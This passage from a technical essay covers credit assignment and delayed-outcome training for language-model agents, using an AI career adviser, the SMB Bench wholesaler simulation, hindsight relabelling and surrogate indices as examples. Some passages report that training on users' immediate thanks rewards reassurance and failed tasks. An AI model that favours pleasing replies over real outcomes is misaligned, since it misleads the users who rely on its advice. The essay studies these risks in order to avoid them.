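Calculating h separately for each situation x is also essential. In the misleading log from the previous section, users with little savings mostly got style B, and style B accounts for only 220 of the 530 good outcomes, or 42%. If h ignored savings, the formula would give style B a negative advantage.

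Harutyunyan and colleagues also developed a version that looks back from later states instead of from the total return. It multiplies each later reward by h ÷ π, which equals 1 if the action didn't affect the chance of reaching that state. Suppose some users are miserable in week 8 because they have flu, which is equally common after both styles. The ratio is 1, so the flu doesn't affect the comparison.

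The researchers tested both versions on tiny artificial tasks structured like career advice, with two actions per step. The first decision determined a reward at the end, and the steps in between looked identical and added random rewards. A value-based learner failed because it relied on predictions made in the identical middle steps. Monte Carlo credit succeeded but got worse as the noise increased. The version that looks back from states handled noise best. The version that looks back from the total return, as in the calculation above, did only about as well as Monte Carlo credit because it had to learn the pattern of the noise.

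An assistant can write too many different responses for anyone to count how often each one preceded a good outcome. *GraphHCA* (2026) identifies estimating h as the method's practical difficulty. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the language model estimate h. They add the successful result to the model's prompt and calculate the probability it now assigns to each action it took. Actions with a higher probability than the episode's average get extra credit on top of the usual GRPO signal. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

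Those gains are substantial, but they come from tasks where the actions lead fairly directly to the result. Zhang warns that knowing the outcome isn't enough to separate luck from causes. A model that reads "the user was happy eight weeks later" may rate the advice as more sensible because of that outcome, much as people judge a heart operation more favorably when the patient survives.

### What today's turn-level methods require

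The current version of Zhang's survey covers 69 papers up to July 2026, of which 56 propose ways of assigning credit. The main approaches for conversations and agents require quite different kinds of feedback:

| Source of a turn's credit | What the developer needs | Career adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Results of different continuations from the same point | A way to restore that point | Not available |
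| A value function | Many finished conversations with results | Possible after months of follow-ups |
| A critic that sees the right answer during training | A known right answer | Not available |
| The model's growing confidence in the right answer | A known right answer | Not available |
| Hindsight by a language model | The result, and a model that can judge causes | Results available, judgement untested |
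| The user's next message | A way to interpret the reaction | Available, but it is close to an immediate rating |

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* uses the last approach with a simulated user and keeps a verified final result as a second reward. In the career example, rewarding a grateful next message could bring back the bias towards reassurance.

The evidence for many of these methods is fairly thin. Of the 42 papers that Zhang checked in full for how they report results, only 10 included repeated training runs, so some reported gains could be due to chance. Zhang considers credit assignment largely unsolved when the reward itself is uncertain, as when it depends on whether a personal assistant's user was satisfied.

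ΔBelief-RL shows how much a known answer helps. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained small models to play 20 Questions, in which the player has to find a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. A larger model answered. After each answer, the researchers measured the probability b that the player gave to the correct word, and calculated

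ΔBelief = log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁

A question that raises this probability from 2% to 8% scores log 4, or about 1.4. The reward for each turn combines a small multiple of this score with the final result and a penalty for repetition and long games. The researchers compare each turn's reward with the rewards for the same turn in 16 attempts at the same word, so a good question can receive credit even in a game the model loses.

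| Success rate on new words | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Trained on the final result only | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Trained with ΔBelief | 24.8% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose model with about 670 billion parameters, scored 14.4%. The trained models also asked fewer redundant questions, and the improvement carried over to customer service and personalisation tasks.

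The method rewards rises in confidence and ignores falls, because this made training most stable. It loses the guarantee of potential-based shaping, since a model could in principle gain reward by losing confidence and regaining it. The penalty for long games limits this. *TRACE* (2026) keeps more of the guarantee for agents that search for answers. Its basic turn credits add up to the difference between the start and the end, so extra steps that make no progress add nothing to the total.

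When a user describes a job offer to an AI career adviser, nobody knows whether leaving or staying will turn out better for them, so there is no known answer like the secret word in a guessing game. The developer could measure the model's confidence that the user will be content, but that measure would be a value function, with the same possible errors as any other.

### A business where mistakes show up weeks later

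The best test so far of how language models handle late consequences is SMB Bench, a simulated grocery wholesaler that Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) present in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*. A model buys fruit and vegetables for 90 days, starting each morning in a fresh conversation with only the business records and its own notebook. It can query the records, compare suppliers, place orders and edit its notes. It can also protect customers from shortages by buying missing goods locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

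Several effects are delayed or hidden. Empty shelves leave no record of what shoppers would have bought. In some versions of a business, restaurants that receive too little order less in later weeks, and their orders can fall by two-thirds after three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short. In others, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. All versions of the same business look identical on the first morning, so a model can't predict at the start which problems will occur.

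There were six businesses in three versions each, and 16 models played each version three times. Five of the 864 runs failed for technical reasons, which left 859.

| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Program that follows expert practice | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
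| GPT-6 Luna (the lowest-scoring model) | −$8,667 |

The fixed rule bases orders on the past 14 days of sales, keeps no notes and never adapts. Only three of the 16 models beat it on average.

For nine of the models, Bansal and colleagues examined 323 quarters in which shortages drove customers away. In 69 of them (21.4%), the model wrote down that orders were falling because of its own earlier shortages. In 12 (3.7%), it also protected all six business customers within three mornings of that note. Grok 4.7 recorded the connection in 26 runs but never acted in time. These percentages somewhat understate the models' performance, since a buyer that protects its customers early may have no losses to diagnose. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had already protected over 90% of its customers' orders by day 14.

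Still, other results show a similar gap between what models write and what they do. When models wrote down a demand forecast, they stocked less than 60% of that amount in 107 of 136 cases. Bansal and colleagues replayed some quarters in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written that it should restock but hadn't. Placing the missing orders raised the quarter's value by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

One run by Gemini 4 Argon is an example of good credit assignment. The model protected two customers on day 2 and left four unprotected. On day 10 it detected that the four unprotected customers had cut their orders by about half while the other two had not, and it protected the four that same morning. The run had a comparison group, like the trials in the previous section, but the model hadn't chosen the first two customers at random.

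### Training by replay from stored mornings

Bansal and colleagues then tried to teach an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to do better. In early experiments they rewarded single decisions about restocking onions. The rewards rose, but profit over 90 days fell, because one order affects delivery fees, spoilage and the cash available for everything else. They also trained an older model to copy successful buyers, using 65,235 actions from the 44 best runs, but 17 of its 24 test runs ended early because of errors such as malformed commands.

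Replay worked better. The simulator can repeat an archived run up to a morning between day 60 and day 85 and restore the business exactly. The model then plays the rest of the quarter four times. All four continuations share the same past and the same later chance events, so everything that happened before the branch drops out of the comparison. A continuation scores 1 if it finishes properly with more profit than the archived run, and 0 otherwise:

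advantage = (score − average score) ÷ average score

If one of the four continuations wins, it gets +3 and the others get −1 each. If all four win or all four lose, the model learns nothing from that morning. Every decision within a continuation still gets the same credit, so the method is Monte Carlo credit assignment over 5 to 30 days instead of 90.

The researchers also tried rewarding profit in dollars. A crash counted as a loss of $65,000, so even a poor run looked excellent next to a crashed one. The model's responses grew longer and longer, and only 69% of runs finished, compared with 94% from the same starting points under the simpler score.

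After four rounds of training on a total of 64 continuations, the researchers tested the model on a business they had set aside. The trained model lost an average of $4,495 over 12 quarters, compared with $5,984 for the same model with the same instructions but without this training. The improvement was $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133 and a 95% interval from roughly $700 worse to $3,700 better. On the business used for development, the two models' scores were also too close to tell apart.

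The training changed behaviour more clearly than profit. The untrained model withdrew protection from customers 5.8 times per quarter, and the trained one did so once. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in 12 to one in 12, which could easily be chance. The model identified the effects of empty shelves about equally often before and after training (85% and 86%), so training mostly made it act on them more consistently. But to keep its promises, it spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, nearly three times as much as GPT-6 Astra, mostly while cheaper wholesale offers were open.

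The evidence comes from one trained model and one test business, so it is too weak to show that replay makes a business more profitable. The failed onion experiment may be more useful for the career adviser, because it shows that rewarding each good-looking step can make the overall result worse.

### Why nobody can replay a user's life

Replay works in SMB Bench because the simulator stores everything that affects the future, including the random numbers. Its customers are formulas, so they don't remember earlier attempts and repeating one doesn't harm them. Nobody has to wait 30 real days for the result, either.

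A transcript stores only the conversation. The developer can reload it up to the question about the contract and have the model write something else, but the user's reply, the talk with their partner and the resignation all followed the original question. Some other methods change the user's goal or label in the old record. This may produce new training data, but it doesn't show what the user would have done if the model had written something else.

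A simulated user could supply the missing reply and even eight weeks of invented events. But SMB Bench is built so that neglected customers order less, and a simulated career would likewise be built on someone's assumption about how checking one's savings affects later contentment, which is what the developer wants to find out. Training on it would teach the assistant to give good advice to people who behave as the simulator's designer expects.

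With real users, the closest substitute is to randomise a single turn. The adviser asks the question about the contract in a random half of the conversations that reach the same point. This measures only the question's average effect, and detecting a six-point difference still takes about 1,080 replies for each version. The developer can randomise several questions independently and use the same users for each comparison, much as the UK trial did with its three choices, but learning how the questions work in combination takes many more users. If replies are scarce, it is better to treat the whole conversation as one action and not try to find out which turn helped.

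## Relabelling past conversations with what happened later

A developer who can't rerun a past conversation can still add what became known later to its record. Researchers call this hindsight relabelling. The added information can be a goal the user turned out to reach, the answer to a forecasting question, or the user's reply.

### Treating a miss as a hit on another goal

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, describe a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. An ordinary learning program would get no reward and learn very little. But the shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right, so it is a good example of how to hit that spot. Their method uses such misses:

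1. Give the program a goal as well as a situation, and let it act.
2. Store each step of the attempt with the original goal and its reward.
3. Store the same steps again with a goal the attempt did reach, such as the place where the puck ended up, and recalculate the rewards.
4. Train on both copies.

In one test, a program had to turn one row of zeros and ones into another by flipping one digit at a time. It lost a point for every step until the rows matched. With 40 digits there are about a trillion possible rows, so a program that starts out guessing almost never succeeds. The standard algorithm could solve the task for rows of up to 13 digits, and up to 50 with relabelling.

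Suppose a user of the career adviser wanted more interesting work and moved to a new firm. In week 8 the work is as dull as before, but the commute is half as long. The developer could store the conversation once as a failure for someone who wants interesting work and once as a success for someone who wants a shorter commute.

The second copy is dubious, because the method assumes that the goal changes what the program does but not how the world responds. That is true of a puck, which slides the same way wherever the net is, but a user who wanted a short commute would have told the assistant different things and asked the new firm different questions, or might have moved house instead. The commute may also have nothing to do with the advice, for instance if the firm changed offices in week 7.

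The user also chooses the goal. If the developer kept only the relabelled copies, every outcome would count as a success at something, and no advice would count as a failure. Relabelling probably suits small, well-defined steps better. If a message asking for more pay gets the user an extra week of holiday instead, it may be a reasonable example of how to ask for holiday.

### Adding the answer once an event has happened

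Forecasts are easier to relabel. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, train a model on events that have already happened, while hiding everything published after the date of the forecast:

1. Pick a past date and collect news articles published up to then.
2. Use only those articles to write a yes-or-no question about a later event.
3. Have a separate model, with access to later sources, establish what happened.
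4. Let the model in training read the old articles, reason about them and give a probability p.
5. Pay it log p if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it didn't.
6. Compare four attempts at the same question, and make the reasoning behind the better ones more likely.

If the event happened and the four forecasts were 90%, 70%, 60% and 40%, the rewards are −0.11, −0.36, −0.51 and −0.92. Subtracting their average, −0.47, gives advantages of +0.37, +0.12, −0.04 and −0.44. This reward penalizes confident wrong forecasts heavily. When the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 99% gets −4.6, while a forecast of 60% gets −0.9. A model therefore scores best in the long run by giving the probability that the evidence supports.

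The training set had 5,120 questions, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The researchers tested the model on 500 more questions made the same way and on 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, all with forecast dates from February 2025 onwards. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between forecast and result, so always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events occur. Lower values are better for both.

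| Model | Brier, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The untrained model was hardly better than predicting 50% every time, so there was a lot of room to improve. Still, the trained model also beat the much larger one on questions written by people outside the project.

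In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search for its own evidence and trained it on more than 2,100 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket. The model's calibration improved by 30–40%, and its search attempts per forecast fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

### Keeping later facts out

This method fails if the model has access to the answer when it makes a forecast. Turtel and colleagues therefore used only events that were settled after the model's knowledge cutoff, and left out articles without a clear publication date. They also did not show the forecasts to the model that determined how each event turned out.

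These are sensible precautions, but leaks are hard to stop completely. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that publishers update pages without changing the date, and that stated knowledge cutoffs are unreliable. One version of GPT-4o denied knowing about a meeting between Biden and Xi in November 2023, but described it when the prompt gave a later cutoff. (The model may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October.)

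The choice of questions can reveal the answers. If someone in 2025 tests a model using only settled questions, and one asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been settled until 2026. A developer who relabels only career conversations that already have a clear ending would make a similar mistake, since a quick resignation is known sooner than a success that takes years.

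Search-engine date filters are especially leaky. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports an audit of Google's filter on 393 settled questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. A forecasting model's Brier score improved from 0.24 with clean documents to 0.10 with badly leaking ones, a larger improvement than Turtel and colleagues got from training.

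The career adviser's developer also has to keep later information in the assistant's memory out of the week-0 prompt. By week 8, the stored notes on a user may include "started at the new firm in March". If the developer rebuilds the prompt from those notes, the model will seem to predict a decision that the prompt already contains. It is safer to save the exact prompt in week 0.

### Why forecasts are easier to train than advice

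A model's forecast doesn't change who wins an election, so a developer can use one result to grade any number of forecasts, including those from models built after the election. For past elections, the developer doesn't have to wait, because the results are already known.

The result of advice applies to the answer the user received. If the developer has a new model write four responses to last spring's question about the smaller firm, the developer can't use the user's contentment to grade any of them directly.

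A private forecast does carry over. In week 0, the assistant could estimate how likely the user is to be content in week 8, without showing anyone the estimate, and the user's week-8 reply could then be used to score it. This trains a predictor like the value functions above, but the assistant would still need a way to choose its advice. Forecasts can also change what users do once users see them.

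### Comparing each word with and without the user's reply

Another kind of relabelling uses the reply itself. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the fact that a model often answers better once it has seen the user's next message. They measure that change and train it back into the model:

1. Take a conversation x, the response y and the user's next message o.
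2. Show the same model the conversation again, with o added as a message from the future that should guide its answer.
3. Go through the original response token by token, and compare the token's probability with and without o.
4. Make tokens whose probability rose more likely, and tokens whose probability fell less likely.

The advantage of the i-th token is

Adv(i) = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) ÷ π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

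In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The assistant writes "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 60% without the complaint and 3% with it. The comma's advantage is then log(0.03 ÷ 0.6), or about −3. If the probability of "YES" itself rises from 70% to 90%, its advantage is +0.25. The model learns which part of the answer was wrong, and nobody has to write a better one.

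The training data came from WildFeedback, a set of about 20,000 real conversations chosen because they contain reactions such as complaints and requests for changes. Removing about 6,000 that had no second user message left 14,000 conversations with some 50,000 replies. The researchers also tried 14,000 conversations picked at random from WildChat, the larger collection that WildFeedback comes from.

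| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before | After WildFeedback | After random conversations | Qwen3-4B before | After WildFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard-v2, maths and code | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
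| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

The gains were mostly small, but they required no ratings. Two other models also improved slightly on most of the benchmarks. When the user changed the subject, the advantages were close to zero, so irrelevant replies did little harm.

The study used only the next message, which usually arrives before the user has acted on the advice. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows how training on such early reactions can go wrong. Small models worked for simulated users by day and were trained each night on attempts that the users had seemed to approve of. In a customer-service test, the customers could see the conversation but not whether the agent had done the task. The program that chose the training examples interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it chose were failures for which the customer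 had thanked the agent. A user who thanks the career adviser for its reassurance is in much the same position, because they can't yet see whether the reassurance was justified.

### What a report from week 8 would change

The obvious extension is to replace the next message with the report from week 8. Nobody has tested this, and there are reasons to doubt it would work as well.

One problem is that the formula contains no score for how good the outcome was. Suppose the model used the report only as a clue to which style the user had received. Of the content users, 52.8% got style B, so B's advantage is log(0.528 ÷ 0.5) = +0.055 if the user is content and −0.066 if not. With 56% of its users content, style B averages about +0.002. Style A has the same average, so training would favour neither. The method works only if the model treats the reply as a reason to answer differently, and a reply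 like "I took the job and I'm miserable" doesn't make it clear what to change, as "I said YES or NO only" does.

Another problem is that the report contains facts nobody had in week 0. A model that reads about the lost client will favour words that warn against the firm, and training would then push the assistant to warn people for reasons it can't know. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this a privileged imitation gap. With one common training objective, the best the model can do is match the average of what it would have written if it had known each possible outcome, which may only make it less certain. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, describes experiments in which giving such information to the teaching copy of a model made reasoning models up to 17% worse.

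It may help to turn the report into comments on particular parts of the advice. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared two kinds of added context for maths problems. A complete correct solution lowered the probability of nearly every token in the model's attempt, including correct steps, because the solution was worded differently. Comments that copied the correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones lowered probabilities mainly near the errors. At their best, models trained with such comments were right in 36% of attempts, compared with 31% for full solutions and 20% for only a right-or-wrong reward. The test had just 30 problems.

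For career advice, a reviewing model could read the week-8 report and mark the questions the assistant should have asked, given what it knew at the time, such as who the firm's main clients were. The reviewer would have to avoid hindsight bias.

### The luck problem

A simpler approach is to collect the conversations that ended well and train the model to imitate them. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, use a refined version. They train a model on responses together with the feedback each one got, good or bad, and afterwards ask it for a response of the kind that gets praise. In theory, the probability of a response is then

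π(a | x, praise) ∝ π(a | x) × P(praise | x, a)

where ∝ means "proportional to". If praise depends on the quality of the text, this is reasonable. It can go badly wrong if the developer asks for a good outcome that depends on luck.

Take people who want to invest some savings. Half of them buy a risky share, which triples the money of 5% of its buyers and leaves the rest with nothing. The other half buy an index fund, which returns 1.05 for every 1 invested. The developer now asks for advice of the kind that comes before "my money tripled":

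- risky share: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025
- index fund: 0.5 × 0 = 0

All the probability goes to the share, because everyone who tripled their money had bought it. But on average the share returns 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 per unit, against 1.05 for the fund. The user needs to know what usually happens to people who buy the share, and the data leaves out the 95% who lost everything.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that more data doesn't help. In its example game, one action always earns 1 point, and another sometimes earns 1 but loses 2.5 on average. A model trained on games that ended with exactly 1 point takes the losing gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17 points, however many games it has seen. Goal relabelling has the same weakness. If a cautious saver happens to triple their money on the share, step 3 turns the purchase into an example of good advice for people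 who want to triple theirs.

Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that imitating successes never makes the policy worse if success is a yes-or-no result and is exactly what the developer wants more of. Each response's new probability is its share of the successes, so one round raises the career adviser's style B from 50% to 52.8%, and contentment from 53% to about 53.2%. This is very slow. Style B would reach 76% after ten rounds, which would take about a year and a half if every round needs fresh eight-week reports.

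Developers can speed this up by raising the bar, for example by imitating advice only when the user rated their decision ten out of ten. Russo finds that a moderately high bar can help because it separates good options from mediocre ones more sharply. A bar that is too high favours options with unpredictable results, as with the risky share.

### Taking luck out of the label

The most direct remedy is to keep the failures in the training data and train on average results, as methods that use the ordinary advantage do. Developers who prefer to imitate successes have other options.

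Russo suggests that the developer scale every result to between 0 and 1 and label it a success with that probability, which makes the labels random but fair. If the developer divides the investment returns by 3, a tripled stake always counts as a success, a lost stake never does, and the index fund's 1.05 counts 35% of the time. The share now succeeds in 5% of cases and the fund in 35%, so imitating the successes cuts the share's probability from 50% to 12.5%.

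Paster and colleagues instead group past attempts by what the program did, independently of luck, and label each attempt with its group's average result. Here the "bought the share" group would average 0.15 and the "bought the fund" group 1.05. A model asked for 1.05 then recommends the fund. On scales where the best possible average is 1, this raised performance from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

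In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) do something similar without averaging. They train a compact description of each attempt's future that leaves out anything revealing how chance events turned out. To act, the model samples several of these descriptions and follows the one with the highest expected return.

Both methods have to learn what counts as chance, which is feasible in a game because a program can process millions of moves. The career adviser's records contain only a conversation and a short reply, and a chance event such as the lost client may appear in neither. The only practical option may be to group conversations by style of advice, but the developer would then be comparing averages again, with the same risk of confounding.

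### Reports on a model the company has replaced

By the time the week-8 reports arrive, a newer model may be giving the advice. Training a model on responses that it would no longer write itself is called off-policy learning. The usual correction resembles the weighting for missing replies. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the formula, where π₀ is the old policy, π the new one and r the reward:

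estimated average reward of the new policy = average of [π(a|x) ÷ π₀(a|x)] × r

Suppose the old model used each style half the time and the new one uses style B 80% of the time. Each report on style B is then weighted by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and each report on style A by 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. Of 1,000 old users, 280 were content after style B and 250 after style A, so the estimate for the new model is (280 × 1.6 + 250 × 0.4) ÷ 1,000 = 54.8%. This estimate is correct, and the developer didn't have to wait another eight weeks for it.

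The correction can't supply results for answers that the old model never gave. Suppose the new model uses style B half the time and otherwise suggests a trial week at the new firm, which the old model never suggested. The formula gives 0.5 × 56% = 28% because it counts every trial week as a failure. If the developer had scored contentment as 0 and discontent as −1, the formula would count every trial week as a success. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that with such gaps, training can choose a bad policy even with unlimited data.

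They compare three ways to handle this: forbidding answers the old model never gave, estimating the results of those answers from similar ones, and keeping the new policy from relying on them too much. The third worked particularly well in their experiments. For the career adviser, it would mean recommending the trial week sparingly until some reports on it come in.

Weights for whole responses can also become very large, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under the new model, the response's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and one user's report can outweigh all the others. Developers therefore usually limit the weights, which reintroduces a little bias.

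*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a small test of such limits on school maths problems. A model of about a billion parameters trained on batches of its own answers that were up to 32 updates old by the end. It did as well with limited weights as it did when trained on fresh answers. Accuracy was 3.5 to 6.3 points lower with unlimited weights or no correction, and in one of two runs unlimited weights did worse than no correction.

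Limits don't prevent the harm from old data in every setting. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for every algorithm when the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16, with or without the paper's correction. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) compares training runs of 4,096 updates each. A model that generated all its data at the start averaged 45.7 on maths benchmarks, and one that generated its data in four stages averaged 48.0. Old data therefore keeps much of its value, but occasional fresh data helps.

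In these experiments, "old" means a few or a few thousand updates ago, and the problems have answers that never change. A report on career advice given last spring may concern a different model altogether, and hiring may have slowed since. Weighting adjusts for how often each answer appears, but not for changes in the job market or in who uses the assistant.

The correction also needs the old model's probabilities. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 without these probabilities, and acknowledge that this biases their method. Simply imitating the old answers was far worse, lowering Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because some of the answers came from weaker models. The career adviser's developer should therefore save the probability of each response in week 0, along with the prompt and the model version, because it may be impossible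 to calculate once the old model is gone.

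## Training before the outcomes arrive

A developer who doesn't want to wait for the week-8 reports can predict the outcome from what users do in the first week, or simulate the outcome and show it to whoever rates the advice. Either way, the accuracy of the prediction or simulation limits how good the training can be.

### Predicting week 8 from week 1

Suppose the career adviser's developer sends users a short message after one week. It turns out that 60% of style B's users have checked their contract and savings, compared with 30% of style A's. The developer also has older follow-ups, from before the comparison began. In these, 60% of the users who had checked were content after eight weeks, as were 45% of those who hadn't. If the same rates hold now, the developer can predict contentment for each style:

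- style B: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 45% = 54%
- style A: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 45% = 49.5%

The predicted gap of 4.5 points is smaller than the true gap of 6, but the prediction ranks the styles correctly seven weeks before the reports arrive.

Checking is a short-term indicator here, and a developer may have several of them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine them into one prediction:

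1. Take old data in which the long-run outcome is known, and fit a model that predicts it from the early measures and from people's circumstances at the start.
2. Run a new experiment and record only the early measures.
3. Use the fitted model to predict each participant's outcome, and compare the average prediction in the two groups.

If the indicators' effects on the outcome add up, the developer can multiply the style's effect on each indicator by that indicator's weight in the old data and sum the results. In the example, this gives 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045, or 4.5 points.

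The method needs about 40 users per style to distinguish a 60% checking rate from a 30% one, compared with 1,080 to detect the gap in contentment. It needs fewer partly because a prediction made in week 1 isn't affected by chance events in the following weeks.

The predicted gap is less precise than it looks, though. If the old data contain 500 replies from users who checked and 500 from users who didn't, the 15-point difference between them could be off by about 6 points either way. That error alone could move the predicted gap by nearly 2 points, and adding new users wouldn't reduce it. In *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), 26 experts from online platforms and universities draw on their experience with such predictions. They warn that the usual margins of error leave out the possibility that the index itself is wrong, and that a precise estimate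 which later fails can destroy people's trust in the method.

### What has to be true

Athey and colleagues make three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** The new experiment has no confounding beyond the circumstances the developer has recorded. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy.** Among users with the same early measures and the same starting circumstances, the style makes no further difference to the outcome.
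- **Comparability.** Users with the same early measures and circumstances do equally well in the old data and in the new experiment.

In the career example, style B may also help in ways that the week-1 question doesn't capture, for instance by prompting people to negotiate a longer notice period. That would violate surrogacy. Alternatively, checking may matter more than it used to, which would violate comparability. If 64% of users who check are now content, compared with 44% of those who don't, the shares of content users under the two styles are exactly 56% and 50%.

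The developer can't tell which it was, because the old data don't include the two styles and the new data don't yet include the outcome. But the developer can calculate how large an error a violation could cause. Suppose the old rates still hold overall, but style B could raise or lower contentment by up to 5 points among users who did the same checking. By Athey and colleagues' formula, the true gap could then be anywhere from about 0 to 9 points.

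Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work in the 1980s. In Riverside, 5,445 people were randomly assigned to have access to the programme or not. Over the next nine years, access raised the employment rate by 6.4 percentage points on average. The researchers set these long-run results aside and tried to predict them from the first few quarters of Riverside data, using the nine-year records of 13,725 people at three other sites as the old data.

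| Quarters of early data | Average effect on employment so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's benefits faded over time, so the effect measured after six quarters was nearly twice the true long-run effect. The index corrected for this with six quarters of data, but with only one quarter it was much further from the truth than the uncorrected estimate. Researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only by checking against the long-run results. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of indices that have matched long-run outcomes in several studies. Developers of AI advisers would need a similar library for advice.

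Tests elsewhere have found errors in both directions. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared surrogate estimates with the results of nine long-run randomised trials in development economics, and the estimates tended to be too low. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes one reason they can be too high. People in the old data may have received further help later, and the index attributes the benefit of that help to the early measures. If users who checked their contracts in the past often went on to see a lawyer, checking will look more useful than it is.

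For training, it matters more that the index leads to good choices than that it gets the size of an effect right. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested this with a rule for deciding how to treat different customers, using revenue over 18 months as the outcome. A rule learned from the index did about as well as one learned from the real outcome, although Sigerson and colleagues point out that this comparison had little statistical power. Rules learned directly from the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

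### When the indicator and the outcome move in opposite directions

Sigerson and colleagues think it is rare for a change to look good in a short experiment but turn out to be harmful. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched decisions based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments. The exceptions mostly involve prices, aggressive attempts to make money from game players, and content quality.

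Microsoft's search engine Bing is one such exception. When the company deliberately made the results worse, people put more effort into refining their queries, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Facebook switched off some of its ranking rules against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

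Asking someone about their savings also differs in quality from reassuring them, so career advice may well be one of the exceptions. The long-run outcome in these experiments was usually activity or revenue, and a company can predict both very well without learning whether its users are better off.

Statisticians speak of a surrogate paradox when a change improves an indicator that normally goes with a better outcome, yet makes the outcome worse. This can happen because the change does harm by a route the indicator doesn't capture, or because a hidden common cause affects both the indicator and the outcome. Suppose cautious people are more likely to check their contracts, and also more likely to be content because they turn down bad offers anyway. If that explains the whole 15-point difference in the old data, persuading other people to check doesn't make them more content, but the index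 still predicts a gain of 4.5 points. If style B's questions also scare a few people away from good offers, contentment falls while the index rises. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the same pattern on online platforms, with more engagement in the short run and fewer customers in the long run. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the index for data with hidden common causes.

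Sigerson and colleagues prefer to learn the weights from past experiments instead of ordinary records. The developer would use earlier randomised comparisons of answer styles to see whether the styles that raised checking also raised contentment. This requires at least as many long experiments as there are indicators, and few companies have that many.

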